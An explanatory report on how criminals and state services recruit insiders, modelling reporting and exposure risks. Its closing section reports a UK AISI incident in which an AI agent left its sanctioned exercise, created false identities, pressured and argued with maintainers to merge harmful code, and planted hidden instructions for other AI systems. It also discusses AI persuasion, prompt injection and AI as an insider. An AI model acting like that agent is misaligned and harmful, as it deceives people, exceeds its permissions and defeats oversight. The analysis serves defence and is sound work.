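Military prosecutors have also charged two air force technicians with doing paid tasks for Iran. One allegedly sent training material about fighter aircraft and pictures of his base. The two said they broke off contact after refusing tasks that involved weapons, but investigators say they later tried to resume it for the money. NEWSru.co.il's *Подано обвинение против четырех подозреваемых в работе на иранскую разведку* adds that eight other soldiers are suspected of knowing about the spying and not reporting it. If they did know, reporting by colleagues failed as a safeguard in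 this case.

The same article describes three soldiers and a civilian who allegedly began doing tasks for Iran as minors, before their military service. They filmed places including an air force technical school where some of them studied. Conscription puts a large share of young Israelis near military secrets, so a teenager who sprays graffiti for money may have useful access a year later. Something similar could happen in a country without conscription if a disposable recruit later took a job at a bank or power station.

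Chinese recruiters have had more success with people who hold privileged information. The Five Eyes bulletin mentions revoked clearances, so at least some of those involved had clearances. Kevin Mallory's spying also began with a LinkedIn message, but it is unclear whether the sender was messaging hundreds of people or had picked him out. MI5 cites a NATO maritime scientist convicted in Estonia, whose handlers claimed to work for a think tank, but they may have chosen him individually.

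On a site that shows where people work, a recruiter could do serious harm even if very few people accept. Suppose a recruiter contacts 20,000 people who all have useful access, and one in 1,000 agrees to supply secrets. That would produce 20 insiders, more than the 16 Americans in the PERSEREC database whom foreign services recruited after 1990. If the recruiter instead wrote to 20,000 people at random, and only one in 1,000 had useful access, the same acceptance rate would produce an average of one insider for every 50 such campaigns. These rates are invented, and not everyone MI5 counted had valuable access.

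### What the arrests mean

Some officials see the arrests as a sign that bulk recruitment works badly. Estonia detained a record 16 people with suspected links to Russian intelligence in 2025. A spokeswoman for its security service says in *Record number of Russian intelligence agents exposed in Estonia* that "easy" recruits are exposed quickly. Indrek Kannik, who directs an Estonian defence think tank, calls the method "trash fishing" because so few attempts succeed. Richard Moore, then head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, said that the criminals Russia hires are unreliable and that the authorities can usually catch them.

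Arrests may also deter others. Dagens' *ISW* relays a Bloomberg report from August 2025 in which American and European officials said that sabotage had slowed, partly because arrests and prosecutions had made recruiting harder. They also cited other causes, including the demands of the war in Ukraine. Any deterrent effect seems to have been brief, since The Insider reports that the campaign accelerated again that autumn.

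A German security source quoted by The Week disagrees, calling low-level recruits "cheap, fast and safe" for Russia. The 2024 fire at the Marywilska 44 shopping centre in Warsaw destroyed almost 1,400 shops, and Poland's prime minister says Russian secret services ordered it. Three Ukrainians received prison sentences in October 2025, but investigators had still not identified the person who started the fire, according to 24sata's *Otkriven ruski plan za Europu*. Western officials say that Russian military intelligence keeps at least two layers of intermediaries between itself and the people who carry out attacks, so even a recruit who confesses may know nothing about the officer in charge.

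Payment on proof also protects the recruiter's budget. Suppose 100 people each agree to start a fire for $3,000. If the police stop 80 of them in time, the recruiter pays $60,000 for 20 fires. If the police stop 90, the recruiter pays $30,000 for ten. Better policing prevents ten more fires, but the recruiter still pays $3,000 for each fire that happens, although each one takes more of the recruiter's time.

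Recruits who fail still take up investigators' time. Jarvis (2026), in *National Security (State Threats) Bill*, reports that MI5 had 35% more people under investigation for threats from foreign states in 2025 than a year earlier, although that figure covers much more than hired amateurs.

Russia seems to have found amateurs inadequate for some jobs. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that, according to the ABW, Moscow is moving from one-time recruits towards more professional operations that use organised crime networks. The new sabotage cells prefer former soldiers, police officers and mercenaries. Arkadiusz Nyzio, a researcher quoted by 24sata, thinks the professionals are supplementing the amateurs, whose attacks had tested how well the state could respond. The huge number of adverts in 2026 supports his view, since Russia would hardly need them if it had stopped using disposable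 recruits.

A recruiter in Moscow who hires people for arson can probably keep going after losing most of them, because the next advert will bring more. Losing an employee who can approve payments or open customer accounts is more serious for a recruiter, because few other people can do the same job. The employer can also close off the access and warn colleagues, and every further approach at that company is another chance for someone to report it. Private groups also lack the protection that Russian and Iranian officers get from their governments, and their members can be arrested abroad, as Muhammad Fahd was.

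## The risk of detection when many insiders are approached

Every person a recruiter approaches may tell an employer or the police, and one report can end a scheme. In August 2020 a Tesla employee turned down $1 million and reported the man who offered it.

Egor Kriuchkov, a 27-year-old Russian, entered the United States on a tourist visa. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian National Arrested for Conspiracy to Introduce Malware* (2020), he promised to pay once the employee had put malware into the company's network. He and his partners would then copy data and threaten to publish it unless the company paid a ransom. He travelled from California to Nevada several times in three weeks to persuade the employee. After the FBI contacted him, he drove overnight from Reno to Los Angeles and asked an acquaintance to buy him a plane ticket, but the authorities arrested him on 22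 August.

The employee told the company, which promptly contacted the FBI, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian National Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy to Introduce Malware*. Acharya (2020) reported for Reuters that the employee alerted the FBI directly. The department did not name the company, but Good Morning America reported that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had confirmed it was Tesla.

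The offer was more than four times the $225,000 that would have tempted the invented employee in the earlier example, so a large sum does not make an approach safe for the recruiter. The employee may have doubted that the money would arrive, or may have been honest. The case is public only because somebody reported it, and an employee who took a similar offer and was never caught would not appear in any court record.

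### The chance that nobody reports

Suppose each person approached has the same chance r of reporting it, and nobody's decision affects anyone else's. After n approaches, the chance that nobody has reported is:

(1 − r)ⁿ

| Reporting rate (r) | 1 approach | 10 approaches | 20 approaches | 100 approaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 90% | 82% | 37% |
| 5% | 95% | 60% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 80% | 11% | 1% | About 1 in 5 billion |

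If 5% of the employees approached report it, then by the 14th approach it is more likely than not that at least one has. Even a low reporting rate therefore protects an employer well against a recruiter who contacts staff in bulk. It offers very little protection against a recruiter who approaches only one employee, as Kriuchkov seems to have done, because that approach would go unreported 95% of the time.

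A careful recruiter may also face a lower r than a careless one. The half-suggestions that American officers learned to use in the Second World War leave a person with little to report, and someone the recruiter has befriended over months may refuse privately instead of calling the police.

### Whether an acceptance or a report comes first

A recruiter doesn't need everyone to keep quiet forever, only to find enough willing people before the first report. Let a be the acceptance rate, and suppose the recruiter approaches people one after another until somebody reports. Each person accepts, reports or does neither. People who do neither change nothing, so only acceptances and reports matter, and the chance that the next of these is an acceptance is a ÷ (a + r). The chance of k acceptances before the first report is:

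(a ÷ (a + r))ᵏ

| Acceptance rate (a) | Reporting rate (r) | One acceptance before a report | Three acceptances before a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20% | 0.5% | About 1 in 8 million |
| 1% | 5% | 17% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 1% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 5% | 1% | 83% | 58% |

All of these rates are invented, and the results vary enormously. The important quantity is the ratio of a to r, which is the average number of insiders the recruiter gains before the first report. It is 0.2 in the second row, and having the money to contact more people does not change it.

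Schemes that need several insiders are therefore much more likely to fail than schemes that need one. In the second row, a rule that makes a recruiter find three willing employees instead of one cuts the chance of success from one in six to one in 216. The real reduction is probably smaller, since a first recruit can bring in colleagues who are less likely to report a friend, as happened at AT&T.

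The formula also assumes that the first report stops the recruiter. This was evidently untrue of the Chinese campaign on networking sites, which continued after MI5 warned the public about it. A recruiter may also contact many people at once. If 100 people receive an offer on the same day, with a at 1% and r at 5%, there is a 99.4% chance that somebody reports it, but also a 63% chance that somebody accepts.

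### Workplaces where nobody reports

Coworkers are not independent of one another, because they share a manager, an opinion of the security department and memories of what happened to the last person who complained.

Suppose half of all workplaces have a reporting rate of 10%, and in the other half nobody ever reports. The average is still 5%. If a recruiter approaches 100 people in 100 different workplaces, chosen at random, the chance that nobody reports is still 0.6%. If all 100 work in one randomly chosen workplace, the chance is about 50%, because the outcome depends almost entirely on which kind of workplace it is.

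An average rate, such as one from a national survey, would hide this problem. An employer would also gain more from improving the silent workplaces than the good ones. Raising the rate in the silent workplaces from zero to 2% would cut the 50% figure to about 7%, while doubling the rate in the good ones, from 10% to 20%, would barely change it.

A model of whistleblowing in Britain's National Health Service suggests how such silence can arise without anyone arranging it. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (Ercole, 2026) describes a game between a whistleblower, the managers and a group of colleagues. Each colleague has a rough idea of how serious the problem is and must decide whether to back the report by giving evidence. Doing so invites questions about the colleague's own conduct.

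In the model, colleagues support a report only if the problem seems serious enough. That threshold is higher when testifying is more trouble, when they are more implicated themselves, and when managers want more supporters before acting. People who privately believe the report may therefore all stay silent. Ercole also finds that protecting whistleblowers from dismissal can increase the number of reports without increasing the number that managers accept. For an employer facing a recruiter, r should therefore include only the reports that somebody acts on.

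The model only partly fits bribery, because an employee who has just refused a stranger's offer has usually done nothing wrong and needs no colleague's support to report it. It applies better once several people in an office have taken money or have known about it for some time. The eight Israeli soldiers suspected of keeping quiet about two colleagues' work for Iran may be an example, since each week of silence would have made it more awkward to speak up.

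### How quickly a warning has to travel

When an employee reports an approach, the report protects other staff only if the company warns them in time. Suppose a recruiter approaches ten people a day at a company, and each has a 1% chance of accepting. If the company takes a week to warn everyone after the first report, the recruiter reaches another 70 people, and the chance that at least one accepts is about 50%. If the warning goes out within a day, the chance is about 10%. These figures optimistically assume that nobody who hears the warning accepts.

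The company can also act on a report at any point before the access is misused, and this period varies a great deal. João Roque of C&M Software met his recruiter in March 2025, and the theft did not begin until 30 June. If the recruiter had approached anyone else at C&M and that person had reported it, the company might have had weeks to change logins and ask questions, rather than the hours that remained once the theft began. No public account records whether this happened.

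When an employee reports a recruitment attempt, the report helps other companies only if they hear about it. The hackers who bribed Coinbase's support staff in India reportedly tried other outsourcing companies as well, but a report at one of those companies would not have protected Coinbase unless someone had passed it on. Companies may hesitate to share such reports because doing so can make them look badly run, even when the employee refused the offer.

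### Exposure after recruitment

The recruiter's risk does not end when somebody accepts, because everyone who knows the secret can reveal it. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, offers a formula for this. He was testing theories such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings, and wanted to know how long that many people could keep quiet. For a group of constant size, the chance of exposure within t years is:

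L(t) = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)ᴺ))

N is the number of people who know the secret, and p is the chance that any one of them reveals it in a given year, deliberately or by accident. The chance that nobody reveals it in a year is (1 − p)ᴺ, so the chance that at least one person does is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. Grimes uses this second probability as the average number of leaks per year. If leaks occur at random at a steady rate, the chance of none in t years is e^(−t[1 − (1 − p)ᴺ]), and the chance of exposure is 1 minus that.

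Oddly, the average can never exceed one leak a year, however large the group, so a secret known to a million people would still have a 37% chance of lasting a year. This limit makes almost no difference for small groups, because their average is very close to N times p.

To estimate p, Grimes took three scandals that did come out and assumed that each had reached a 50% chance of exposure by then.

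| Case | People involved, at most | Years until exposure | Estimated p |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, a surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA) | 30,000 | 6 | 1 in 244,000 |
| Tuskegee study, which left Black men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 1 in 238,000 |
| Unreliable forensic tests at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 1 in 4,100 |

He based his conclusions on the lowest of these values. It implies that a group can have at most 2,531 members to keep the risk of exposure under 5% for five years, and at most 1,257 for ten years.

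Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes's sample contains only exposed secrets. Nobody can count the secrets that were kept, so nobody knows what fraction fail. Three cases that differ so much are also a poor basis for a general rule. Grimes accepts that using exposed cases may make his estimate of p too high.

A second bias works in the opposite direction. For PRISM, Grimes counted the NSA's entire staff of 30,000. If only 300 people had known about the programme, p would be 100 times higher. Grimes chose large numbers on purpose, to be generous to the conspirators, but nobody can say which bias is larger. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, also complains that the sample includes no groups of 10 or 20 people, the size that matters for a ring of recruited insiders.

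Hagen also cites the philosopher M Dentith's point that in all three cases, the person who revealed the secret had discovered the wrongdoing, not taken part in it. This is a flaw for the formula's original purpose. An employer might find it encouraging, because it suggests that colleagues outside a ring can expose the ring. But the employer cannot use the formula to estimate how likely that is, because it does not distinguish between the people who share a secret and the people who might discover it.

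### What each extra member adds

With the highest p from the three scandals, small rings appear to face almost no risk of exposure under the formula. The table compares this value with a p of 3%, which would give a ring of five a roughly even chance of exposure within five years.

| People in the ring | Exposed within five years, p = 1 in 4,100 | Exposed within five years, p = 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 14% |
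| 3 | 0.4% | 35% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 51% |
| 10 | 1.2% | 73% |

The 3% figure is invented, but the middle column is hard to believe when applied to criminals who barely know one another. NSA or FBI staff have careers, pensions and their colleagues' respect to protect by staying quiet, whereas a bribed call-centre worker has much less loyalty to the person paying.

A ring that grows over time falls between these cases. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, fixed a mistake in how his original paper handled groups of changing size. The risk has to be added up period by period, using the number of members at the time. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, applies the corrected method to growing groups. If a ring starts with one person and gains another at the start of each year, a p of 3% gives a 35% chance of exposure within five years, the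 same as for a ring of three people throughout.

How long a conspiracy must stay secret matters as much as how many people are in it. Hagen points out that many conspiracies need to stay secret only until they achieve their purpose. According to LACNIC's report, at least five people took part in the Brazilian bank theft and planned it for at least four months. Even with p at 3%, five people have only about a 5% chance of giving themselves away in four months. If the same five people ran a phone-unlocking business for five years, as Muhammad Fahd did with his recruits, they would probably give themselves away.

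Members can also expose each other without meaning to. Paul Hall, a US Navy signalman who had taken the name Hassan Abujihaad, sent classified plans for the movements of a group of warships to a website that supported al-Qaeda. Herbig relates that British police found the plans on a disk at the London home of the site's founder. Two years after the founder's arrest, the FBI caught Hall's former roommate in an unrelated plot to attack a shopping centre. The roommate told investigators that Hall had cried at news of the London arrest, said "I think this is about me!" and started destroying his videos and emails. The roommate had not helped pass on the plans, but what he knew helped convict Hall, who was sentenced to ten years.

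### Leniency for the first to confess

Competition authorities exploit this weakness in cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree not to compete. Leniency programmes reduce the penalty for members who confess, and they put the most pressure on a cartel when they favour the first member to confess. Ercole proposes a similar amnesty for hospital colleagues who would incriminate themselves by supporting a report.

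The earlier example shows why leniency for the first member to confess could work against a ring of recruited insiders. Conviction would cost the employee $2 million, counting lost pay and prison. If confessing brings the same penalty, an employee who cares only about money has no reason to confess. But if the first member to confess loses only their job, worth $280,000, confessing has the lower expected cost once the employee thinks there is more than a 14% chance that someone else will expose the ring.

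If the employee gives each other member a 5% chance of confessing, then in a ring of three the chance that at least one of the other two confesses is just under 10%, and the employee keeps quiet. In a ring of four the chance is just over 14%, and the employee takes the offer and confesses. An employee who realises that the others are making the same calculation will start to think 5% is too low, so even the ring of three may collapse.

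Offering the same leniency to everyone would weaken the effect, because a member could then wait to see whether investigators were getting close. People who expect leniency also have less to fear when they decide whether to join, so the offer should probably exclude the organiser and require members to give up whatever they were paid. Leniency may not be available at all for serious crimes. Herbig records only three grants of immunity among 209 American spies.

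### What is known about reporting rates

The PERSEREC database shows that tips matter in catching spies, but it cannot supply a value for r.

| Began spying | Tips | All known methods of detection | Tips as a share of methods | Tips per 100 spies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 22 | 66 | 33% | 32 |
| 1980–1989 | 25 | 85 | 29% | 34 |
| 1990–2015 | 24 | 107 | 22% | 36 |

Coders recorded more methods per case in the later groups, as they did with motives, so each tip became a smaller share of the total. The fourth column therefore makes it seem that people have become less willing to inform on spies, while the last column, calculated from Herbig's counts, does not. Because of this difference in coding, Herbig says the figures reveal little about change over time. She also warns that much of the data is missing and that published accounts of how a spy was caught may be vague or even doctored.

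The database also leaves out people who refused, and a tip could come from a spouse, a defector or a foreign government instead of a colleague.

Police forces offer closer evidence, because officers receive many bribe offers and some have to report them. Moldovan police officers reported 86 attempted bribes in 2022 and 494 in 2025, according to Moldpres' *Around 500 attempts to bribe reported by police officers* (2026). Interior ministry staff reported 469 in the first half of 2026, nearly 60% more than a year earlier, according to Rudenco's *Moldova's Interior Ministry Reports 469 Bribery Attempts in 2026* (2026). The increase may reflect officers' integrity, as the interior minister says, or the public may have started offering more bribes. The figures can't distinguish between these explanations, because nobody knows how many offers went unreported.

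Staff may find it easier to report outsiders than colleagues. Stiripesurse reports that Romanian interior ministry employees told the anti-corruption directorate about 103 offers of money in 2019, but denounced corrupt colleagues in only 34 cases. The gap could also arise because employees encounter far more offers than corrupt colleagues. If staff do hesitate to report colleagues, a recruiter who works through existing employees is more dangerous than one who sends messages from abroad.

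Companies can measure something similar by sending staff fake phishing emails, which imitate attempts to trick people into giving up a password, and counting how many staff report them. This is a useful test of whether staff know whom to tell. It is a weaker guide to whether they would report a bribe, because an employee loses nothing by reporting a fake email, while one who reports a real offer gives up the money and may worry about becoming a suspect.

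No one has published an acceptance rate or a reporting rate for real approaches by recruiters. There are also no good estimates of how much the failure to report is concentrated in particular workplaces, how long warnings take to reach other companies, or how often members of small criminal rings expose one another. The reporting rate may be the easiest of these to measure. Employers see only the approaches that are reported, but investigators who seize a recruiter's phone could count the people contacted and check how many had told anyone.

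## What AI changes for a small group or an AI system with funds

There seems to be no confirmed public case of an AI agent recruiting or paying an insider. AI companies or the police may know of undisclosed attempts. For now, the evidence comes from persuasion experiments, a website where AI agents can hire people, and a British safety test in which an AI agent pressured a stranger.

Recruiting an insider involves finding people, talking to them, persuading them, paying them, supervising their work and winning their trust. The table gives a rough judgement of how much easier AI makes each task. It has separate columns for a group of people using AI as a tool and an AI system acting without anyone's instructions, because they would face different obstacles.

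| Input | Small group using AI | AI system acting on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Finding people | Cheap | Cheap |
| Conversation | Cheap in text | Cheap in text, very hard in person |
| Persuasion | Cheaper, but untested for serious crimes | Cheaper, but untested for serious crimes |
| Payment | About as hard as before | Harder, because it has no legal identity |
| Supervision | Cheap for simple tasks | Cheap for simple tasks, but nobody corrects its mistakes |
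| Trust | Scarce | Scarcer |

### How persuasive AI is

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human persuader without being told which, and then rated it again. A control group discussed a non-political topic with an AI model.

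| Persuader | Number of people | Change in agreement, compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points |
| AI models | – | About 13 points |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, researched them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

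The AI seems to have won by supplying more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared, and its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants largely could not tell them apart.

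A recruiter who uses AI to pose as a human contact would therefore have to give up some of the AI's advantage. Participants rated the slower AI as more human, and instant 300-word replies to every message would soon look odd coming from a business acquaintance. But even the slower AI matched some of the world's best debaters, and a recruiter could run many copies of it at once. Recruiters might not always need to hide their use of AI, either, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

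In the fourth experiment, participants decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. On average, those who had talked to an AI model gave 21.3 pence more than the control group, while those who had talked to one of 18 professional canvassers gave 6.6 pence more. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for years.

Giving away part of a small bonus is a much smaller sacrifice than risking prison. The hypothetical employee in the earlier example estimated the expected cost of selling secrets at $225,000, and no experiment has tested whether AI can persuade someone to accept a risk of that size. The participants had also agreed to a paid conversation, whereas an employee can stop replying to a stranger.

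The effects also faded. In September 2026 the researchers followed up with participants in the policy experiments, most of them about ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable after about four and a half months. The fading matters most to a recruiter who needs years of cooperation, and much less to one who wants a single password. A recruiter could also keep talking to the same person, but the researchers did not test whether repeated conversations make the effect last.

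If AI tripled the acceptance rate for bribes from 1% to 3%, as it roughly tripled donations, and 5% of people still reported the approach, the chance of an acceptance before the first report would rise from 17% to 38%. Assuming the same effect for bribes is generous to the recruiter. AI might also lower the reporting rate by persuading people not to tell anyone. But a long, insistent conversation might alarm more people into reporting it, and would leave them with a written record to hand over.

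### A website where AI agents hire people

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents offer people paid tasks. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) covers the 303 tasks on public view on 20 February. Of these, 99 came through channels designed for software rather than through the ordinary web page.

Some of these posts show clear signs of automation. One account posted 20 tasks, typically 28 seconds apart. Other tasks required workers to send their results to an address that works only on the poster's own computer, a mistake that a program is more likely to make than a person. But a person can use the same software channels, or tell an AI agent exactly what to post, so the data cannot prove that any AI system acted alone. Workers had even less evidence, because the site described the poster as human for 300 of the 303 tasks, including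 all 99 that came through the software channels.

Mehta and Deshkumar, working separately at first, sorted the suspicious tasks into six kinds of abuse.

| Kind of abuse | Tasks | Median price |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering or checking information | 12 | $10 |
| Opening accounts for someone else | 8 | $13 |
| Manipulating social media | 5 | $1 |
| Abusing referral payments | 5 | $4 |
| Impersonating someone at work or in interviews | 4 | $60 an hour |
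| Help with login codes | 1 | $60 |

The summary of their paper gives a median price of $25 for abuse, but that figure covers all tasks, including harmless ones. The counts in the table add up to 35, but they count 51 abusive tasks in their later test of screening rules and do not explain the difference. They describe their counts for each kind as indicative.

Few of the tasks led to a hire. The posters offered 12,049 places for workers. Mehta and Deshkumar report in one passage that 295 of these, or 2.4%, were filled, but elsewhere they put the share at 0.8%. One of the researchers tried a task by following an Instagram page and sending proof, but the poster never accepted the application or paid. If workers learn to expect this, people offering honest jobs through the site will find it harder to hire.

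AI agents can at least hire people for ordinary errands. Semafor, citing WIRED, describes an AI agent that was helping to run a convention, noticed that beer was running low and paid someone to deliver more. The delivery did not require anyone to betray an employer. Hiring strangers for small jobs is closer to the Russian and Iranian campaigns on Telegram than to bribing staff at AT&T. The pay also differs. ITPro describes an advert that offered a courier company's employee $1,000 a day, which is 40 times the median price of a task on RentAHuman.

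The site provides some evidence about supervision. An automated system posted seven tasks that asked workers to telephone an organisation, such as a public library, and send back answers in a fixed format. Software can easily check whether such answers are complete, but it would have much more trouble judging whether a stolen document is genuine, or whether an insider who has gone quiet is ill, frightened or talking to the police.

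### The British test

On 28 July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute had given several AI models a hacking exercise on a simulated network. One AI agent, running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, instead tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project, whose code anyone can read and offer to improve. The agent looked up the people who maintained the project, created false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

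Nobody had told the AI agent to deceive people. However, AISI had deliberately given it internet access and switched off the developer's filters against hacking, and faulty instructions made some runs appear impossible to complete by the intended route. AISI found no resulting real-world harm and is not sure how far the model treated the episode as fiction.

AISI recorded unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 runs, but most of the 122 used models other than Claude Mythos 5. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic counts nine such runs among the 43 that used Mythos 5, or about one in five. The runs were not fully independent, because some AI agents found and reused accounts that another agent had left behind. The figure is also weak evidence of how Mythos 5 would behave with its filters on and a clearer task.

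This is the closest known case to an AI system recruiting an insider. Without anyone directing it, the AI agent found people with useful authority and talked to them under false names. But it offered no payment, and it tried to deceive the maintainer about the code rather than make him a knowing accomplice.

The attempt also suggests that checking works well against false identities. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that a student at the University of Texas at Dallas spotted the harmful code and warned the maintainer. Two accounts controlled by the AI agent then argued with the student. He told Reuters that he began to doubt his conclusions, but he ran the code in an isolated environment and found that he had been right.

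He could settle the argument because the code was harmful no matter how many accounts praised it. An employee can similarly check a supposed consultancy by asking the company it claims to represent. Such checks protect staff who would refuse if they knew the truth, but they do much less to stop an employee who knows the buyer is a criminal and wants the money anyway.

### What a small group gains

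AI helps a small group mainly by saving labour. Shalev reports that Russian hackers stole about half a million files from a large Israeli company, then used an AI agent to work out how much the company could pay and to plan the negotiation. They demanded $500,000. This was extortion, but recruiters also have a lot to read and write, and AI could do much of it for them.

A group that needs fewer helpers also has fewer people who could expose it. If AI replaced three members of a five-person ring, leaving only an organiser and an insider, the chance of exposure within five years would fall from 51% to 26%. This estimate uses Grimes's formula and the 3% yearly risk per member assumed earlier.

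Forethought, a research organisation, makes a far more ambitious version of this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). It points out that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse an order or warn others. If AI systems could do all those jobs, a leader might seize power without winning anyone's support. Forethought is mainly worried about heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies, who already control large organisations. It says the danger depends on AI far more capable than any that existed in April 2025.

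The argument applies only partly to a criminal group, which has no army to automate. AI can replace the recruiter's helpers more easily than the insider. It might replace the group's translator or negotiator, but it could not have replaced João Roque, whose password the Brazilian thieves needed because he worked at C&M Software.

AI can also expose a group that uses it. Researchers at the security company Symantec captured a criminal AI agent's full instructions by setting up a fake AI service for it to find, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*. To learn as much from a human helper, investigators might have to catch them and persuade them to talk.

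Using AI to contact more employees probably helps the group least, because it brings more reports as well as more acceptances. AI could also make genuine offers less believable. If fraudsters use it to send employees thousands of false offers, and an employee comes to think that only one in ten would pay, a $15,000 offer has an expected value of only $1,500 to that employee.

AI also does not solve the problem of trust, because better-written messages do not prove that the money exists. The police and employers can use AI too, for instance to run more undercover buyers, which would give a dishonest employee another reason to doubt every offer. A well-funded group could pay a large deposit, but Roque's price of about $2,700 suggests that a lack of money seldom stops such groups.

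### What an AI system would lack on its own

An AI system with money but no human partner could probably find employees and write to them, since the AI agent in AISI's test did both. It would have more trouble with anything that requires a body or a legal identity. Roque met his recruiter in a bar, and Egor Kriuchkov travelled to Nevada several times to persuade the Tesla employee. An AI system could hire someone to attend a meeting. One task on RentAHuman, posted through a software channel, asked a worker to meet a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time with a cold drink. But each person hired this way might tell someone else about the plan.

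An AI system also has nobody to catch its mistakes. According to SC Media, the AI agent in the British test targeted a developer who had nothing to do with the task, because it had wrongly concluded that the developer's software would give it control of a system in the exercise. A human partner might have noticed the error. Without one, an AI system with funds might have gone on to offer the developer a bribe.

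The threat of prison makes human recruiters cautious, but it does not apply to software. Operators can switch the software off, but only if they notice a problem. AISI stopped all the runs within about an hour of the first alert. It says it detected the problem after the fact through general security monitoring, because it had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise as it happened.

It is unknown whether an employee would take a bribe from an AI system. Tasks on RentAHuman, a site built for AI agents, attracted a median of 29 applications, so many people will apply for small jobs there. Those applicants had little to lose if the poster didn't pay. An employee selling access would have to trust an AI system to pay and to keep the secret, without knowing who might later read its records.

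Nobody seems to have published a test of whether AI agents offer bribes when they have a budget and a difficult goal. Researchers could run one with a simulated company and staff, which would avoid the danger to real people that AISI's open internet access created. This would show whether AI agents try bribery, but not whether real employees would accept.

### When the insider is software

An outsider may not need to recruit a person if software holds the access. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) argues that an AI system can be an insider because an organisation may trust it, like a person, with access to things it values. It says that the human insiders who can do the most harm are those recruited and directed by a capable outsider, such as a hostile state. The same authors' shorter RUSI article, *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, warns that states or criminals could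 subvert an organisation's AI systems in a similar way, and might use their own AI to do it.

The known cases that Martin and Mercer cite are weak. In one, a Chinese robot led 12 others away from their stations. In another, an AI model traded shares on an inside tip and hid the reason from its manager. Martin and Mercer acknowledge that such behaviour need not involve any intention to deceive. They also say that few cases have come to light because nobody is actively looking for them.

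The US military already runs AI models on classified networks, and its GenAI.mil service has reached more than 1.3 million users, according to *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026). Most American insider-risk rules were written for people and do not clearly cover software. Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing each model in the setting where it will work, monitoring it continuously and adding controls that still work if it evades the tests and monitoring. They accept that a model that misbehaves in a staged test may not do so in ordinary use. Several of them work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for misaligned behaviour.

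They also overstate the similarity in calling the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. A model has no debts, no family to threaten and no grievance over a missed promotion, so MICE does little to explain how an outsider might recruit one. An outsider would have to tamper with its training or instructions. One method is prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the AI system reads. The AI agent in AISI's test also tried this, leaving hidden instructions for other AI systems.

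When a recruiter approaches 100 employees, each makes a separate decision, but if a company runs 100 copies of one AI model, a trick that works on one copy will probably work on all of them. However, the company can also correct every copy at once and record everything the copies read and do, whereas it could never record all its employees' private conversations. The record helps only if a person or another program examines it in time.

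Human insiders would still matter alongside software ones. If an AI system takes over approving payments, a criminal has fewer clerks to bribe but more reason to bribe the people who can change the system's instructions. Forethought describes an extreme case, in which someone at an AI company secretly builds loyalty to one person into a model that many other organisations then use. It recommends that AI companies audit their models for hidden loyalties and that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

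### Checks by AI providers, payment firms and hiring sites

Companies that provide AI models could detect recruitment campaigns that target many employers. If one customer uses a model to write to staff at 30 banks, each bank sees at most its own employees' messages, but the provider could notice the whole pattern. It could then close the account and warn the banks, even if no employee had reported anything.

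Recruitment is harder to spot than hacking, however, because much of it looks like ordinary networking. The filters that AISI switched off were designed to stop cyberattacks and might not flag a friendly conversation about someone's job. Providers also have no control over criminals who run a model on their own computers. The criminals Symantec studied designed their AI agent to use other people's AI services without permission, so that a provider would ban the victim's account instead of theirs.

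Payment firms can make it harder to pay an insider or move stolen money, because banks and most cryptocurrency exchanges ask customers to prove who they are. Tasks on RentAHuman suggest that these checks are an obstacle. One poster offered $150 for each verified account at a financial company, and others wanted workers to pass identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges. They would have no reason to pay for this if they could easily pass the checks themselves. The tasks also show that checking identity only when an account opens is not enough, since someone else may end up using the account. Watching for odd transactions can help later, as it did when a Brazilian cryptocurrency business held back money during the theft from the banks.

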